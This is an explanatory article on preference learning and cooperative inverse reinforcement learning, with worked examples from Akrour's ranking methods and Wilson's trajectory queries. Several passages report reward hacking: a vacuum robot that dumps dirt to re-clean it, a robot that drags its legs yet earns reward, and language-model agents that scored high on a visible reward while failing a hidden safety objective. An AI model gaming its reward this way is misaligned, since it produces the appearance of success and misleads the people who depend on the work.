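# Learning what people want: preference learning and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

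## Why a machine might have to learn what people want

In preference learning, a machine infers what a person wants from the person's judgements or behaviour, so that it can act on it. Programmers use it when they cannot write the goal down themselves. The person may compare two runs of a robot, rank several answers from a chatbot, or do the task while the machine observes. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a formal account from 2016, models this interaction as a game in which the person and the machine work for the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward.

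Somebody has to supply those rewards. The rule for assigning them, called the reward function, gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person, and it is harder to write well than it looks.

### Writing the reward by hand

The textbook example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their introduction to AI, suggested judging by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warned in a footnote that a clever machine would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. A later edition has the version people now usually quote, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) retell in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In that version, a robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, over and over. If the floor holds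 ten units of dirt and each unit cleaned up earns a point, a robot that cleans once and stops gets 10 points. A robot that dumps the dirt and cleans it up again every ten minutes gets 480 by the end of the shift.

The designer could instead reward a clean floor, which is what the owner wanted, but Russell and Norvig point out that cleanness is harder to measure than the weight of dirt in a bag. They also mention electricity and noise. Once those count, the designer has to decide how much dirt an hour of noise is worth, and most people have no such number in mind. Driving, the example in the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to the entry, engineers often put a good deal of effort into adjusting a reward function until the best behaviour under it is the task they had in mind.

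Suppose a robot stands at a coffee machine with a full cup, four squares from the desk of the person who asked for it. At each step it can go fast and cover two squares, or go slowly and cover one. Going fast spills some of the coffee. A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as "always go fast" or "always go slowly". A trajectory is the record of situations and actions from one run of a policy, such as "four squares away, go fast; two squares away, go fast; at the desk".

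Say the designer's reward function gives 5 points for delivering the cup and takes off 1 point for every step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. The fast run takes two steps, so its return is 5 − 2 = 3. The slow run takes four, and its return is 5 − 4 = 1. Researchers often count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

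where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. With γ = 0.9 the fast run comes to 2.6 and the slow run to about 0.2, so the order stays the same. Where chance plays a part, the measure of a policy is its average return, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest average it can find. Here that policy hurries and spills, because the designer forgot about spilling.

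Specialists make mistakes of this kind too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% reported trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in the field an hour with Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The machine has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance each step. The participants had to choose only four numbers for the reward function, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, usually because it didn't work when food and water were far apart.

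One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible alone, but together they make drinking forever the best policy. A machine that stays at the water and drinks gets 0.3 at every step, up to 60 over the whole run, while walking to the food risks a long stretch at −1. Booth and colleagues traced such errors to participants' habit of choosing numbers by how good each situation was. They found that 83% did this, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. This was one toy world, though choosing rewards for a kitchen or a road would hardly be easier.

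A designer can now have a language model write the reward function, which helps, but unevenly. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, compared five systems that use language models to design rewards for simulated robots. When the task was to make a four-legged robot canter, the systems' scores for a correct footfall pattern ranged from under 1% to about 71%. They also describe how a robot instructed to trot can pull itself along on its front legs, drag its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward. Their own method has a second model watch videos of the robot and report what is wrong, since many behaviours are "easier to recognize visually than to encode in a reward function". All the systems ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which was no longer a leading model by late 2026, so a newer one may well do better.

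Language models also exploit faulty rewards when they act as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which frontier models scored high on the visible reward but did badly on a hidden safety objective. They did so with no training on the task, and reinforcement learning did not correct it.

### Showing the machine what to do

A person who cannot write down a goal might demonstrate it instead. In imitation learning, the person performs the task and the machine learns to do what the person did in each situation. The machine learns only a policy, not the goal behind it, so it fails when circumstances change. If somebody moves the coffee machine to another floor, a robot that copied the old route won't find it, but the robot could look for a new route if it had learned that the goal was to get coffee.

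Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims at that kind of understanding. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a reward function. It assumes that the behaviour it observes is good at achieving something, and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is best. Because a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, they also gave algorithms for picking one, including an algorithm for the realistic case in which the machine has seen only a limited number of trajectories.

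That ambiguity does little harm for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot that learns coffee is desirable by watching someone's morning routine should help that person get coffee, not try to get coffee for itself. And a person who knows the robot is watching may do better to teach it than to make coffee as efficiently as possible.

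Imitation and IRL both require someone who can do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape, which no one can control well enough to give a demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind, where the desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so the expert can neither say what a single robot should be rewarded for nor show it what to do. A poor demonstration can be worse than none. If an amateur drives the robot into a wall, and the machine assumes the amateur is good at getting what they want, it will infer that the amateur wanted to hit the wall.

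### Judging instead of doing

Most people could not control the motors of a four-legged robot well enough to make it trot, but they could tell from a few seconds of video whether it was trotting or dragging its back legs. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) builds its method on the idea that an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it, or recognise which of two attempts comes closer. The expert and the machine also need no common language, since the expert only has to see a difference between two physical performances.

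A person asked to compare two clips also doesn't have to invent a scale. Someone who gives the first clip 7 out of 10 may later see one so much better that even a 10 would be too low. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

The drawback is that a choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows a whole series of good choices. Akrour and colleagues draw a similar contrast between IRL, which starts with an expert's trajectory assumed to be better than anything the machine has produced, and their own robot, which learns only whether its latest attempt was better than its best so far. A method that relies on comparisons therefore needs many of them or has to choose its questions well. Judging is also easier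 than demonstrating only when the person can see what matters. For example, a video of a robot carrying a cup of coffee won't show that the coffee is cold.

### The human model

Demonstrations and comparisons are things people do, so to infer what people want from them, a machine needs an assumption about how actions relate to wants. This assumption is called the human model. Suppose a person walks past the tea and pours a cup of coffee. If the machine assumes that people notice every option and take the best, it will infer that this person prefers coffee, but if it assumes that people often overlook the tea, it will infer very little. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) starts from the need for such an assumption and examines what happens to IRL when the assumption is wrong. Learning from comparisons depends on a human model just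 as much, and both methods need the model to be close enough to the truth.

The usual choice is the noisy-choice rule. It assumes that people tend to pick the better option, sometimes slip, and slip less often as the gap in value grows. Take two clips A and B, where a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory, and write R(A) and R(B) for their returns. Then

P(the person picks A) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

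Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The two coffee runs had returns of 3 and 1, so with β = 1 we compare exp(3), about 20.1, with exp(1), about 2.7. The chance that the person picks the better run is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. With β = 0 the person picks either run with equal probability, and with β = 3 the person errs about once in 400 choices. For a given β, the chance depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88 with β = 1.

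The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, long before its use on robots, as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores. In the same decade the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard worked on a more general rule for any number of options. Each option has a weight, and the chance that someone picks it is its weight divided by the total. With two clips, and exp(β·R) as the weight, this rule becomes the formula above. Christiano and colleagues liken the formula to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

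When the options are single actions or whole demonstrations, researchers tend to call the rule the Boltzmann model, after its counterpart in physics. With this model, IRL no longer has to assume that the expert is flawless. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, used it to infer preferences from simulated demonstrators who acted imperfectly. The resulting policies served the demonstrators' preferences better than the demonstrators' own behaviour had. The model doesn't help, however, when nobody can attempt the task.

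### Learning from one answer

Once a machine has a model of how people answer, it can use Bayes' rule to infer a person's reward function from their answers. After each answer, the probability of a reward function is proportional to its previous probability times the probability of that answer if that reward function were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir brought this method to IRL in 2007, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to calculate a probability for every candidate reward function.

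Suppose the coffee robot has two candidate reward functions. Under "hurry", delivery adds 5 and each step subtracts 1, as before. Under "care", delivery adds 4, each step subtracts 0.5 and a spill subtracts 2. The person watches both runs and says which is better. Assume β is 1.

| Candidate | Return of the fast run, with a spill | Return of the slow run, no spill | Chance that the person picks the slow run |
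|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Care | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |

The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 on each candidate, and the person picks the slow run. "Hurry" now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 and "care" a weight of 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the posterior probabilities, about 0.14 for "hurry" and 0.86 for "care". Before the person's answer, the fast run was worth 2 on average across the candidates and the slow run 1.5, so the robot would have chosen the fast run. Afterwards the averages are about 1.3 and 1.9, so it chooses the slow run.

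If the robot assumes that the person is much more careless, with β = 0.1, the same answer raises the probability of "care" to only 0.54, and the robot keeps hurrying. If it assumes that people never err, a single answer rules out "hurry", even if the person misclicked. The update also cannot find a reward function that the designer left off the list, so a person who chose the slow run because fast wheels are noisy will still push the robot towards "care".

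### Four approaches

Akrour and colleagues, beginning with *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), have a robot perform a whole behaviour, ask an expert to rank it against earlier ones, and use the rankings to estimate which behaviour to try next. Wilson and colleagues ask the expert to compare pairs of short clips that start from the same situation, and treat each answer as evidence about the policy the expert would like to see. Christiano and colleagues fit a neural network to people's comparisons of clips to estimate the reward function, and train the machine on those estimates at the same time. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person a player too, with the same payoff as the machine, which gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn.

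## Akrour's approach: ranking a robot's whole behaviours

Swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots do together what none of them could do alone, led Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag to use comparisons. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) likens programming a single robot to designing an ant so that the colony does its work. An expert who cannot reward the ant or show it what to do can still see when the colony is doing better.

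Simulators help less with swarms than with single robots. The computation a simulation needs grows faster than the number of robots in it, and robots of the same make differ slightly, so a policy that works in the simulator may fail on the real machines. The three researchers therefore wanted a robot that could learn without a simulator, from a person who only ranks what it does. It also had to need no more than a few dozen rankings, or a couple of hundred at most.

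### Show, rank, fit, search

The robot first performs two policies, and the expert ranks them. The method then repeats four steps. From all the rankings so far, the robot works out a utility, a formula that scores any run. It searches on its own for policies with high scores. It performs the most promising one from start to finish while the expert watches. The expert then ranks this behaviour against the ones the robot has shown before.

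The search saves the expert most of the work. In a maze experiment, the robot tried 70 policies by itself between questions, and the expert saw only the best one.

To score a run, the robot needs a description that captures its behaviour, because the expert judges the behaviour and never sees the numbers that define the robot's policy. The policy is a small neural network, defined by 121 numbers, that turns the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. These numbers describe behaviour poorly because, as Akrour and colleagues later explained, a small change in such numbers can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, after which everything it does may be different.

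At each time step the robot has ten readings, eight from its sensors and two from its motors. It keeps a list of typical combinations of these readings, called sensori-motor states. If every reading is within 0.45 of the corresponding value in a listed state, the time step counts towards that state. Otherwise, the robot adds the readings to the list as a new state. A run is described by the share of time the robot spent in each state. In the experiments the list stayed below 1,000 states.

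For example, the robot might have found only three states so far: a wall close ahead, open floor all round, and a gap in the wall beside it. If it spends 60% of a run facing a wall, 30% on open floor and 10% beside a gap, that run is represented as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

With this description, no engineer has to tell the robot what to track, such as its distance from the goal, which a robot without a simulator often can't measure. But the description loses the order of events, so a robot that finds the gap and then the wall looks the same as one that finds the wall first. The number of states also grows exponentially as the states get finer, which Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag considered the main limitation of the method.

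### From rankings to a utility

The utility of a run is a weighted sum:

utility(run) = w₁·μ₁ + w₂·μ₂ + …

where μ₁ is the share of time the run spent in the first state, w₁ is the weight of that state, and so on. The weights amount to a reward function over sensori-motor states, and the utility is the average reward per time step.

Every ranking restricts the weights. Where the expert put run i above run j, the robot requires

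utility(i) − utility(j) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ, with ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0

The term ξᵢⱼ, the slack, is zero when the weights respect the ranking with a margin of at least 1, and it grows as they fall short. The robot then chooses the weights that minimise

½·(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C·(the sum of all the slack)

The first part penalises large weights, which selects the smallest when many sets of weights fit. The second part adds a penalty of C for every unit of slack. The margin of 1 only sets the scale of the weights.

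Suppose the expert prefers run B, with time shares (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), to run A, with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the penalty on slack is high enough to keep it at zero, the smallest weights that satisfy the ranking are about −1.54 for the wall, 0.38 for open floor and 1.15 for the gap. Run A then scores −0.69 and run B 0.31, exactly 1 apart. A new policy with time shares of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) would score 0.73, so the robot predicts that the expert will prefer it to both runs, although nobody has told the robot what the gap is for.

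A state's weight can change as the robot improves. A state on the way out of the starting corner may have a high weight while most policies never leave the corner, then lose it once better runs go further. A state that no run has visited has a weight of zero, which gives the robot no reason to look for new ones. The search therefore adds a bonus for policies that visit different states from the earlier behaviours. It increases the bonus after a success and reduces it after failures. In each round, the robot makes seven random variations of its best policy, runs them all, and continues from the best.

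### The maze and the two robots

Akrour's team designed the method for robots without simulators, but ran all the 2011 experiments in a simulator so that others could repeat them. A program took the place of the expert.

In the maze, the robot has 2,000 time steps to get from one end to a zone at the other, and a good route takes about 1,000. Its sensors reach only six centimetres, so all places away from the walls look the same to it. The simulated expert preferred the run that came closer to the zone or got there sooner, and declared a tie when the runs differed little. On average over 41 repetitions, the robot reached the zone after showing the expert 39 policies. Without a learned utility, when the expert had to rank every policy the search produced, the robot needed 140. A robot that based its utility on the network's 121 numbers did no better than one without a learned utility, which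 suggests that most of the saving came from the way the robot described its runs.

In the second task, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together from random starting places. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot visited while the other was near. Under most policies the robots wander apart, and their sensors can hardly tell another robot from an obstacle. The learned utility cut the number of rankings about tenfold in this task.

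The researchers also tried a search that ignores the expert and looks only for behaviours unlike the earlier ones. It did worse than the expert alone in both tasks. On a 4 by 4 grid, though, it found an optimal policy at about the 20th attempt, while the preference-based robot needed about 30. A robot can find the goal in such a small world by trying everything, and it needs the expert's guidance only when there are too many behaviours to try.

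### Choosing the next behaviour: APRIL

The novelty bonus was a rule of thumb. APRIL, the 2012 version, replaced it with a calculation of how useful it would be to show the expert a given behaviour. It also simplified the expert's job, which was now only to say whether the latest run was better than the best so far.

After a few rankings, many sets of weights still fit. The 2011 robot chose one set and relied on it, whereas APRIL takes all of them into account. Suppose only two utilities are left, and they are equally likely. Under "gap", the expert wants the robot to go through the gap, and under "wall", to patrol along the wall. The robot can show behaviour A or behaviour B next.

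| Behaviour | Utility under "gap" | Utility under "wall" | Average | Average if the expert keeps the better of this and the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Behaviour A has the higher average, but the robot would learn nothing from the answer, because the expert will prefer A to the best so far under either utility. Behaviour B is a gamble that costs little. If the expert likes it, the robot has a behaviour worth 9, and if not, it still has the old one worth 5. The average of the two is 7, so APRIL shows B. This quantity is the expected utility of selection:

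EUS(x) = the average, over all utilities that fit the rankings, of max(utility of x, utility of the best so far)

The idea comes from research on recommendation systems, where a website may offer a customer several cars and learn from the choice. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved that, for customers who choose without error, the best set of options to recommend is also a best question to ask, if one looks only one question ahead. Under these conditions, the website does not have to choose between offering things the customer will like and learning the customer's taste. In the example, the best pair to offer is A with B. The expert would end up with 9 under "gap" and 6 under "wall", or 7.5 on average, and no other question could lead to more.

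The result also saves a lot of computing. To find the best question directly, a program has to work out what it would recommend after every possible answer to every possible question. With 506 options this took two weeks, while Viappiani and Boutilier used an approximate search to find good sets to recommend in 0.05 seconds.

APRIL gives up a little of this guarantee because it always compares the new run with the best so far. In return, the expert has only one run to watch per question. APRIL also can't average over all the weights that fit, since there are infinitely many in hundreds of dimensions. Instead, it fits one set of weights assuming the expert will prefer the new run and another assuming the expert won't. It estimates the chance of each answer from how easily the weights fit. In a test with 1,000 random points, Akrour and colleagues found that this shortcut came close to the full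 calculation, though less so as the number of dimensions rose to 100.

### Mountain car and cancer treatment

They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems. In the mountain car problem, a car has to reach the top of a mountain within 1,000 time steps, and the policy controls only its acceleration. In the cancer problem, the policy sets a simulated patient's drug dose for twelve months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the patient may die.

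A program played the expert in both problems. In the car problem, it preferred the car that reached the top soonest or came closest to it. In the cancer problem, it preferred the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end. The IRL method, which started from an expert's run, found the best policy on its second attempt in the cancer problem and after about seven attempts in the car problem. APRIL caught up after about 15 rankings in both. The researchers also ran a general-purpose search method, which never caught up.

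Fifteen answers is very few to ask for in place of an expert who can perform the task. But the simulated experts never made a mistake, and APRIL assumed that they wouldn't. The judge in the cancer problem also weighted a unit of tumour size and a unit of toxicity equally. Doctors differ on that trade-off. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (2024), a talk that looks back on this work, Akrour cites it as a reason why some rewards have to be personal.

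### Mistakes by real people

In 2013 the team tried the approach on a real robot, with themselves as the experts. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe the trial in *Interactive Robot Education*, where they call the new method Interactive Bayesian Policy Search, and in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*. A small wheeled robot, an e-puck, had to drive up to another robot that stood still with its lights on, as a first step towards docking with it. The robot used its camera image to identify which of 16 states it was in. Fifteen states combined five distances with three directions, and the last was "nothing in sight". After each run of 80 time steps, the expert triggered the robot's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse", and returned the robot to the start.

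The researchers repeated the training five times, and each time, after five answers, the robot had a policy that reached the goal. In one of the five, the expert made a mistake on the third answer, preferring a run that had spent much less time at the goal. The weight of "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others, so losing sight of the other robot appeared to be the aim. The robot recovered one question later.

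Sometimes the experts also found two runs equally bad. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* therefore allows a third answer, "neither better nor worse", which the expert gives by triggering the side sensors. The robot then records the ranking in both directions, which steers it towards utilities that give the two runs about the same score.

These were five short trainings on an easy task, and the judges had invented the method. Still, the results led Akrour and colleagues to conclude that APRIL's assumption of faultless answers "hardly holds" with a real robot. On a harder task, in a simulated grid of 25 squares, only 75% of the runs reached the target behaviour after 60 answers. The researchers blamed too small a sample of candidate utilities. They also noticed that the later policies explored too much, and suspected this was because the simulated judge preferred whichever run reached the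 goal first and gave no credit for staying there.

### A threshold for errors

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues developed the human model from these trials and tested it on more tasks. The robot now starts with all directions of the weights equally likely and updates a posterior over them after each answer, instead of settling on one set of weights. The coffee robot did much the same with "hurry" and "care".

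The model of errors is simpler than the noisy-choice rule, under which an error is always possible, however large the gap in value. Here there is a threshold δ (delta), and the person makes no errors at all when the gap z between the two utilities is larger than δ. For smaller gaps,

P(the person picks the better run) = ½ + z/(2δ)

With a threshold of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the chance is 0.5 + 0.2/1 = 0.7. With no gap the person guesses.

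The robot doesn't know the threshold. It assumes that each answer comes with a fresh threshold, which may lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum M, and it averages over the possibilities:

P(the person picks the better run) = ½ + z/(2M) · (1 + ln(M/z)), for gaps z up to M

A larger M therefore means that the robot trusts the person less. For the same gap of 0.2, a robot with M = 0.25 assumes that the person is right 99% of the time, compared with 88% for M = 0.5 and 76% for M = 1.

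A fixed threshold would let the robot learn faster from a consistent person, but one large mistake could keep it from ever finding the right utility. With a fresh threshold each time, the robot can treat the mistake as a momentary lapse. A fresh threshold also allows for the person changing their mind or several people taking turns.

| Task | Answers needed | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 squares | about 30 | simulated |
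| Nao robot, 13 states | about 10 | not specified |
| Nao robot, 20 states | about 24 | not specified |
| Cart-pole | about 2 | simulated |
| Bicycle | about 15 | simulated |

In the grid world, the machine has 300 time steps to reach the best squares, and half its moves fail at random. Akrour and colleagues thought 30 answers was quite a lot for such a small world. They blamed the way behaviours were described, by the share of time spent in each square, which leaves out which squares are next to each other.

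The Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, had to learn to reach a posture such as a raised hand. The harder version of the task took at least ten actions, twice as many as the easier one. Each result is an average of five training runs.

In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to move so that a pole on top of it stays upright. Two answers were enough for the machine to learn this, but it also relied on nine features to describe each run and on a model of the cart's motion estimated from 33,000 recorded steps. The features were spread over the pole's possible angles and speeds, and one was close to the balanced position. The bicycle was a harder test, with 210 numbers to set in the policy. Each controller either let the bicycle fall within 300 time steps or kept it up for all 30,000.

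Wilson's method, which compares short clips, needed about 15 queries for the cart-pole and about 20 for the bicycle. Akrour and colleagues attributed their advantage on the bicycle to learning a utility over behaviours, which had about a fifth as many unknowns as Wilson's policies. The comparison is rough because the two teams set up the bicycle task differently. Unlike a simulated judge, a person is also more likely to misjudge a long run because they have to remember it.

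### How distrust leads to more mistakes

In the grid world, the simulated judge erred according to the threshold model, with a maximum of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The machine assumed a maximum that was either correct or too high. When it was too high, the machine underrated the judge's competence.

How fast the machine learned depended mainly on the judge's actual competence. With the most competent judge, it learned quickly even when its estimate of that judge's competence was lowest, and faster than with a moderately competent judge whose competence it had estimated correctly. But the most competent judge made more mistakes when the machine underestimated that competence. Since the judge was the same, the extra mistakes had to come from the questions the machine chose.

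Suppose two utilities are equally likely, and the person says which of two behaviours is better. The first utility agrees with the answer by a gap of 0.2, and the second disagrees by the same amount. A machine with M = 0.25 raises the probability of the first utility to 99% after this one answer. A machine with M = 1 raises it to only 76%, and needs four such answers in a row to reach 99%. Meanwhile, the machine with M = 1 keeps showing poor behaviours that differ little in value, and people make more errors when the gap is small. With a threshold of 0.5, a person is right 90% of the time when the gap is 0.4, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.05. These errors slow the machine's learning further, so the comparisons it offers stay poor.

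The opposite happens when the machine trusts a competent judge. The machine soon shows behaviours that are easier to tell apart, so the judge makes fewer errors and the machine learns even faster. The beginning matters most, because the first behaviours are nearly all bad and the judge makes the most mistakes then.

The mechanism is convincing, but the experiment tested only the effect of distrust. The machine never assumed a maximum that was too low, so the results don't show what happens when it trusts a careless person too much. The researchers also programmed the judge's errors to depend only on the gap. They suspected that real people would make the spiral worse, since someone who sees one useless behaviour after another may become discouraged and answer inconsistently.

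### Similar behaviours in later work

Later methods replaced the time shares and linear utilities with deep neural networks, which can handle much richer tasks but need far more answers. In 2024, Akrour put the number at 500 or more, called it unrealistic, and observed that most research still used simulated users. The number mattered to him because he hoped to help farmers decide when to water and fertilise, and farmers are unlikely to answer that many questions.

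Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, return to the problem of questions that are hard to answer. They observed that a machine with a single policy ends up asking people to compare clips that look much alike, so they train three policies at once. One maximises only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for being easy to tell apart from the rest, as long as they score at least 90% as well as the first. The person then compares clips from different policies.

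Driss and colleagues imitated human confusion by making the simulated judge answer at random whenever two clips had nearly the same return. When "nearly" meant within 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a simulated walking task, against about 400 for QPA, a leading method with a single policy. When the judge could tell any two clips apart, the two methods were about equal. On a simple navigation task, PB² did much better than QPA after four answers, but its lead had disappeared by ten. The experiments used no human judges, so whether people find the more varied clips easier to compare remains untested.

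## Wilson's approach: comparing clips with a hidden target policy

An expert who ranks whole runs has to watch and remember them. Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University instead show the expert two short clips of a simulated machine, both starting from the same situation, and ask which is closer to what the expert would have done. They call this question a trajectory preference query. In most of their experiments a clip covered about ten time steps, while a full run can last thousands.

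The model assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, which the machine is meant to infer from the expert's answers without estimating a reward function. Akrour's robots learned a formula for scoring runs and then had to search for a run with a high score. Wilson's machine doesn't need that search, because it can follow the target policy once it has learned it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists only one other line of work that learns a policy directly from preferences. Most methods learn some kind of scoring formula first.

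### From two clips to an answer

To say which clip is closer to the target, the model needs a measure of distance. Numbers such as positions, angles and speeds describe the machine's situation and its action at each time step. The distance between two clips is

distance = the sum, over all time steps, of (gap between the situations + gap between the actions)

Suppose the coffee robot is at the coffee machine and the clips last two steps. Its positions are 0, 2 and 4 in the fast clip, and 0, 1 and 2 in the slow one. The positions differ by 0, 1 and 2, and the speeds differ by 1 and 1. These differences add up to 5, which is the distance between the clips.

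Suppose the expert would have set off slowly, because the coffee sloshes most at the start, and then sped up. The expert's run would pass through positions 0, 1 and 3. By the same sum, it is 2 away from the slow clip and 3 from the fast one. A target policy may act partly at random, so in general the model uses d(clip), the average distance from the clip to the runs that the target policy would produce from the same start.

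The expert usually picks the clip with the smaller average distance, but not always:

P(the expert picks clip 1) = Φ( [d(clip 2) − d(clip 1)] / σ )

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and σ sets how noisy the expert's choices are. Statisticians call this a probit rule. With distances of 2 and 3 and σ = 1, the expert picks the slow clip with probability Φ(1), or about 0.84. With σ = 2, the probability falls to 0.69.

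The rule works much like the noisy-choice rule, but it uses differences in distance instead of return and assigns a lower probability to large errors. For a gap of 3, the probability of a mistake is about 1 in 740 under the probit rule with σ = 1, compared with about 1 in 21 under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1.

### Working back to the policy

Before the first question, the machine needs a prior, its starting probabilities over policies. The policies in the experiments score each action by a weighted sum of features of the situation, and choose higher-scoring actions more often. A policy whose weights are all zero acts at random. Wilson and colleagues gave each weight a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a variance of 2, which makes very large weights unlikely. After each answer, the machine updates the probabilities of the policies with Bayes' rule, as the coffee robot did for "hurry"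 and "care".

The coffee robot has only four candidate policies if each policy sets one speed at the machine and one afterwards. Say each candidate starts with a probability of 0.25, and the expert picks the slow clip.

| Candidate target policy | Distance to the fast clip | Distance to the slow clip | Chance of picking the slow clip | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 5 | 0 | nearly 1 | 0.50 |
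| Slow, then fast | 3 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Fast, then slow | 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Always fast | 0 | 5 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

One answer has nearly ruled out "always fast". It has also put "always slow" slightly ahead of the true target, because the expert saw no clip that started slowly and then sped up.

Real policies have too many weights for a table, so Wilson's program samples policies from the posterior with Hybrid Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possible weights in small steps and uses the slope of the posterior to find the more probable regions. To work out the slope, the program runs each policy it considers several times from the start of each clip and measures how far the results are from the clip. At the end, the machine adopts the most probable policy in the sample.

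### Choosing the next question

In the example, asking the first question again would be mostly a waste, since "always slow" and "slow, then fast" predict the same answer. Wilson and colleagues propose two ways to find a better question.

The first is query by disagreement. The program draws a starting situation and two policies from the posterior, and estimates how far apart their clips would be. If the distance is above a threshold, the expert sees the clips. Otherwise the program draws again. If no pair passes after a set number of attempts, it uses the pair that differed most. When σ = 1, the threshold is about 1.64. For pairs above it, the expert will pick the right clip at least 95% of the time if one of the policies is the target and involves no chance, because Φ(1.64) is 0.95. The threshold guards against the near-identical pairs that slowed Akrour's learner.

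The coffee robot would probably draw its two leading candidates, whose clips are 2 apart. If the expert prefers the clip that starts slowly and then speeds up, the probability of the true target rises from 0.42 to 0.89.

The second way, expected belief change, compares many possible questions before asking one. For each question, the program adds up how much the posterior probability of every policy would change after each of the two answers. It averages the two totals, weighted by how likely each answer is, and asks the question with the highest average. On a scale from 0 to 2, repeating the coffee robot's first question would give an expected change of 0.27, while comparing the two leading candidates would give 0.88. The calculation took about ten times as long as query by disagreement.

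Neither rule accounts for whether the difference between two policies matters to the expert. APRIL chose questions that were likely to lead to the best behaviour, but a machine that learns only a target policy has no measure of how good a behaviour is except its closeness to the target.

### Four simulated tasks

Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with choosing questions at random, by drawing two policies from the prior and ignoring all earlier answers. Besides the mountain car, the cart-pole and the bicycle, they used the acrobot, a two-link robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has to swing up into a handstand using only a motor at the hips. The learner never received rewards, which the researchers used only to measure how well the learned policies did.

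| Task | Weights in the policy | Steps per clip | Benefit of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | large |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 10 or 20 (the paper gives both) | large |
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | slight |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | slight |

The machine learned the target policy in all four tasks, even from random questions. In the mountain car task, however, it needed more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 questions chosen by expected belief change. In this task and the cart-pole, large regions of the policy space produce almost the same behaviour, so two random policies often gave clips that were hard to tell apart. Later random questions also tended to resemble earlier ones. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement in every task except the bicycle.

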